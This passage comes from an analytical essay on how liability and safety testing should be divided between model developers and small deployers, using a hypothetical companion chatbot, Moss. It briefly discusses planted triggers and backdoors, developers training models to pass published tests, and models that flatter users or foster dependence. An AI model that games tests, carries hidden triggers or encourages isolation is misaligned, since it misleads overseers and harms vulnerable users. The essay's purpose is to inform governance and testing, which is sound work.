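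The participation test may also work against suppliers that ask questions. A supplier that asked about Moss, as PIRG would like, and then helped Lowtide adapt its model for lonely users could look more like a participant than one that asked nothing.

### What bankruptcy does to claims

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer in a court-supervised sale (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Chapter 11 normally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with unresolved injury claims have to file them in the bankruptcy, and a buyer can often acquire the business without taking on the old claims.

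Secured lenders, who have a right to particular assets, receive their money first. Most injury claimants have no such right, so they share what is left with other unsecured creditors. Suppose a company sells for $50 million and owes $30 million to secured lenders and $100 million to unsecured creditors. Before legal costs, the unsecured creditors would receive 20 cents per dollar owed. Liability insurance might add to this.

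Families who have already received their settlement money can usually keep it, although a court can sometimes recover payments a company made shortly before bankruptcy. Any unpaid part of a settlement usually becomes an unsecured claim. The pause in lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, so someone who hasn't settled could still sue Google. Whether that person has a solvent company to sue could depend on the component theory. The same would be true for Moss's users, since a company with five staff could not pay many large claims.

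### The new EU rules on defective products

EU countries must bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage.

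Lowtide would be liable as the manufacturer of Moss. The upstream developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made Moss defective. The user could claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies would settle their shares afterwards.

A component's maker has a defence if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The upstream developer would probably argue that Lowtide's persona caused the problem. Lowtide's best evidence against this would be its tests of the bare model. If the model encouraged dependence even without Moss's prompt, the developer's argument would be much weaker.

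The directive also lets a company avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence in some cases. The company's budget doesn't matter. The defence might protect Lowtide from liability for a backdoor that no known method could detect, but it wouldn't cover a habit that a forty-exchange conversation would have revealed.

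Claimants will also have an easier time with technical evidence. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant documents and can presume a defect if a company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist probably isn't liable under it, even if the role-play training caused the harm. Lowtide would still be liable, because it put the hobbyist's model into a commercial product.

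Small companies get no general exemption. The one special rule for them lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from a small supplier of software components. That would help Lowtide if it sold Moss's software to a large toy company, but not when it buys a model from a large developer. Lowtide can't use its own terms to exclude liability to an injured user, yet the developer's terms may limit what Lowtide can recover from the developer. Lowtide could therefore pay for most of the harm from a disposition it had no part in creating.

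## Who should test what?

The upstream developer can test its model before anyone builds on it and retrain it if it fails. Lowtide, the downstream company, knows that Moss's users are often alone and talk to him for an hour at a time. People who disagree about who should test mostly disagree about which advantage matters more.

### The case for testing upstream

A model's developer has the weights, the training records and far more money than most of its customers. If it fixes the model, every product built on that model gets the fix. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares three ways to deal with companies that modify a foundation model and make it riskier. It mostly favours putting duties on the original developer.

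A government could directly regulate companies that build on third-party models. It could then act against a company that had removed a safeguard, and honest companies would know their legal obligations. But there are many such companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Some small firms would leave the market or ignore the rules, and many know too little about the underlying model to find the risks.

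Another option is to make upstream developers responsible for what their customers' modifications might do. Developers could test likely modifications before release, check who their customers are and restrict what customers may change. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But most of these measures don't work for downloaded models, and developers might respond by banning useful modifications or storing customers' chats for longer.

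Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and the courts instead of passing new rules. That is the cheapest option, but courts move slowly, and an injured person would struggle to prove which company had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, in any new regulation, requiring upstream developers to account for modifications. They would wait for evidence of harm before regulating downstream companies, and so far they have found surprisingly few verifiable cases. Even then, the duties would apply only to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk unacceptable. Those companies would have to register and show that the risk was under control.

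This plan is sensible for the dangers the paper focuses on, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It works less well for inherited dispositions. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, and a hobbyist who never tests the result has little reason to suspect a problem. The plan also leaves out companies that use a model without modifying it, so it might not cover Moss if Lowtide only wrote him a prompt.

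### The case for testing the product

Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The developer can't test Moss because it doesn't have his prompt. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which is about systems that infer people's states of mind, states the general principle that neither evidence about a model nor validation for a particular use can replace the other.

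There is also a moral argument that Lowtide should test the model, since the company chose to sell a companion to lonely people and takes their money. PIRG's toy tests suggest that some deployers don't spend even an afternoon checking their products, and a duty to test would at least give them a reason to start.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sets out licence terms that make the user of a model "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate. The terms also require anyone who modifies the model to say so in a model card. Lowtide would benefit from that notice, but it can't judge a model properly if the developer keeps its test results private.

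A fairer rule would match each company's duties to what it controls. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) draws this principle from earlier work on accountability, and adds that a developer should disclose more when its customers have less control. A company that rents a model would then be entitled to more information than one that downloads it, because it has fewer ways to learn about the model on its own.

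### Tests that follow the whole chain

Testing the model and the product separately can still leave a failure unexplained. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how the parts of an AI system affect one another. In its example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply based on a crisis plan. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress, although a test of the language model alone might have found nothing wrong.

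The same could happen to Moss if Lowtide added a filter that blocks medical advice. If a user said her chest hurt and the model told her to ring a doctor, the filter would replace this with a stock line, "I'm always here for you." The model and the filter would both have worked as intended, but Moss would have encouraged her to keep talking instead of getting help.

Lowtide could look for the cause by switching components on and off. With four components that matter (the prompt, memory, filter and compressed copy of the model), there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running 300 short conversations on each, at the earlier price of $65 per 300, would cost about $1,040. With ten components, there would be 1,024 combinations, and testing them all would cost about $67,000. Lowtide would also need the host's help to switch off the host's compression.

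Neumann and Singh observe that usually no single company can see the whole chain, so tests like these need several companies to cooperate. Their paper is an argument supported by a survey of existing audits. It doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm, and most of the methods they call for don't exist yet.

### What economic models predict

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that a rule that applies only to deployers can make products less safe. In the paper's model, the developer does some safety work, the deployer adds more, and the two share the revenue. Suppose, for example, that each unit of safety in the final product earns each company 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

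| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Product must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the product reaches 1.0. A requirement of 0.8 looks harmless, but the developer can now stop work altogether, because the law forces the deployer to get to 0.8 alone. A strict rule for deployers does make the product safer, but it takes all their profit. With a minimum for each company, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they did with no rule. (These numbers assume an equal split of revenue. In the paper, the companies bargain over it.)

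*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), by contrast, finds that minimum standards for the developer or the deployers never reduce safety in its model, though very strict ones could drive companies out of the market. The model has one developer and several competing deployers, and represents safety work as collecting more training data, with diminishing returns. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

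The two models give more similar results for the developer's incentives. In Tsoy's model, the developer's safety work benefits every customer, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may do too little. If its work saves each of a thousand deployers 10 units of safety work, it saves 10,000 units in total. The deployers would be willing to pay for that together, but each one negotiates its own fee.

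Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that safety failures cost the deployer money. The second assumption is doubtful for companions, because people may talk to Moss more and keep paying if he flatters them.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models what helps consumers when two competing firms fine-tune one developer's model. It assumes that more training data makes a product better and that customers respond to both quality and price. The main result is that stronger competition on quality always leaves consumers better off. Stronger competition on price helps them only if computing or preparing data is expensive, because otherwise firms cut back on quality too much. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only when computing and preparing data are both cheap.

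Published test results could strengthen competition on quality by making products easier to compare. But the economic model measures consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, and does not measure safety separately. If buyers see flattery as quality, more competition on quality could mean more flattery. In the economic model, such competition also raises the developer's profits and lowers those of the firms that build on its AI.

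### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud companies have divided security work with their customers for years under a "shared responsibility model". In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which includes its buildings and machines, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes passwords and data. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system, but Amazon does this for a managed database. Outside auditors check Amazon's part, and thousands of customers rely on the same audit reports.

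*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI, in which whoever controls a layer of the system is liable for failures in that layer. Owning Moss wouldn't by itself make Lowtide responsible for layers it can't control.

The moving boundary and the shared audits would suit AI well, since a company that downloads a model can do more of its own testing than one that rents. But the boundary is harder to draw for AI. While a private folder left open to the public is clearly the result of a customer's wrong setting, if Moss tells a user she needs nobody else, the cause may be the model, the prompt or the combination. Neumann and Singh compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes off. So both the model's provider and the company building on it need to test some behaviour.

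### Dividing the tests

The table proposes a division based on the evidence so far about what each company can find and repair.

| Disposition | Who can detect it | Who can fix it | Who bears the harm | Who should test what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and too much agreement | Developer in the model, deployer in the product | Mainly the developer | Users, especially sad or mistaken ones | Developer: failure rates by mood and length of conversation. Deployer: the subjects its users raise |
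| Harmful relational behaviour | Deployer, in long conversations | Both | Lonely or distressed users and their families | Deployer: the finished product. Developer: a set of typical personas |
| Political slant | Anyone with a list of topics | Developer, or a company with the weights | Users and the wider public | Independent testers, with deployers checking their own subjects |
| Planted triggers | Specialists with the weights and training data, sometimes | Whoever trained the model. A deployer can replace it | Users and the deployer | Each company that trains the model: its own data. Specialists: comparison with the parent model |
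| Faults created by fine-tuning | The fine-tuner, by testing before and after | The fine-tuner | The deployer's users | Fine-tuner: the same tests on both versions |

Independent testers should check for political slant because the developer may have introduced it deliberately. DeepSeek, for example, is unlikely to publish a list of the subjects its model censors. Lowtide can do little about planted triggers beyond checking that it has the right file, so a duty to test for them would mostly create paperwork.

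One objection to dividing duties is that each company will assume another has done the work. The hobbyist who fine-tuned Moss's model, for instance, probably won't run the tests in the last row. It would help to require whoever releases a product to hold results for every row, no matter who produced them. If the hobbyist has none, Lowtide would have to run the tests itself or choose another model.

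The backstop shouldn't relieve the developer of responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard argument from the economics of accidents. If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to do too little to prevent it.

Working out each company's share of the blame afterwards is hard. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses pooled compensation as one answer, citing the American vaccine injury fund. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements, without an official finding that a vaccine was to blame. A similar fund could pay Moss's users without a long argument about whether the prompt or the model was at fault. But if every company contributed the same amount, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so contributions should depend partly on test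 results.

### Sharing the cost

The cheapest improvement would be for developers to test each new model with a standard set of personas, such as a friend, a tutor, a romantic partner and a talking toy. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 for 300 long conversations, testing a dozen personas and the bare model would cost $13,000 per release, not counting the cost of reading the transcripts. Lowtide could then run a sample of the same scenarios with Moss. If he failed about as often as the persona most like him, Lowtide could rely more on the developer's figures. If he failed much more often, Lowtide would know to test further.

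Small companies could also pool their tests. If ten companies that use the same model each ran 300 conversations without a failure, the combined 3,000 conversations would reduce the upper bound on their average failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. But one product could be much worse than the average. If Moss failed in 1% of conversations and the other nine never failed, the average would still be 0.1%. Pooled tests are therefore better for studying the shared model than for ruling out a problem in any one character. The companies could also split the cost of a specialist audit that none could afford alone. At an assumed $150 an hour, 240 hours of expert work would cost $36,000, or $3,600 per company.

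Companies outside the pool could read any published results for free, so the pool may need a funder with wider interests. American car insurers, for example, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars made by other companies.

The institute's experience also shows how manufacturers can prepare for a known test. In 2016, it took seven small SUVs that had good ratings for a front-corner crash on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating.

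Developers could likewise train a model to pass a published set of persona tests. A model trained not to isolate users across hundreds of varied personas may really have become safer. To find out whether it has, testers can publish the method and some scenarios, keep other scenarios private, and replace scenarios as they become known. If a model fails 2% of the public tests but 8% of similar private ones, its public score is misleading. Deployers already have thousands of private personas that the developer has never trained on, and could share some with an independent tester.

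Companies could also report failures to the developer. One strange conversation with Moss looks like bad luck, but similar reports from twenty companies would suggest a fault in the model. A useful report would give the model version, the failure rate with and without the persona, and a transcript if the user agrees. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers encourage incident reports and warn customers whose modifications appear to have increased the risk. Lowtide might still not report a failure if it feared that the supplier would suspend its account. Suppliers could promise not to suspend a company for a fault that it reports promptly and is fixing.

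Even short tests take up a larger share of a small firm's staff time. Two weeks of testing by all five of Lowtide's staff is about 4% of their working year, while the same ten person-weeks would be 0.04% for a company with 500 staff. But exempting small companies would be a poor solution, because even a one-person platform like OpenCharacter can reach a huge audience. It would make more sense for testing duties to grow with the number of users and the hours they spend with the product, and for developers to supply the results that every deployer needs.

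### Would outside auditors test Moss?

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 1 January 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The comparable laws in California and New York do not require audits.

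Those auditors would have no reason to talk to Moss. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that they check whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a safety framework, which is mainly a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the law also excludes some harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. Moss's clinginess would be far too small a harm to count anyway, and if he ran on DeepSeek-R1, his model would fall well below the law's computing threshold.

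The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but voluntary. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
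4. an independent board committee that oversees the rest

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

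That freedom could help here, because "alignment" can reasonably include flattery and encouraging dependence, so a company could ask its auditor to check how it tests for them. The six companies have promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and any of the six could include persona tests in theirs. But the accord doesn't require this, and the risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Even if an auditor checked the persona tests, the audit would cover the developer's controls and leave Lowtide's prompt, memory and filter untested.

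California's Adam's Law comes closer because its independent audits will apply to companies that operate companion chatbots, though smaller ones are exempt for the first three years.
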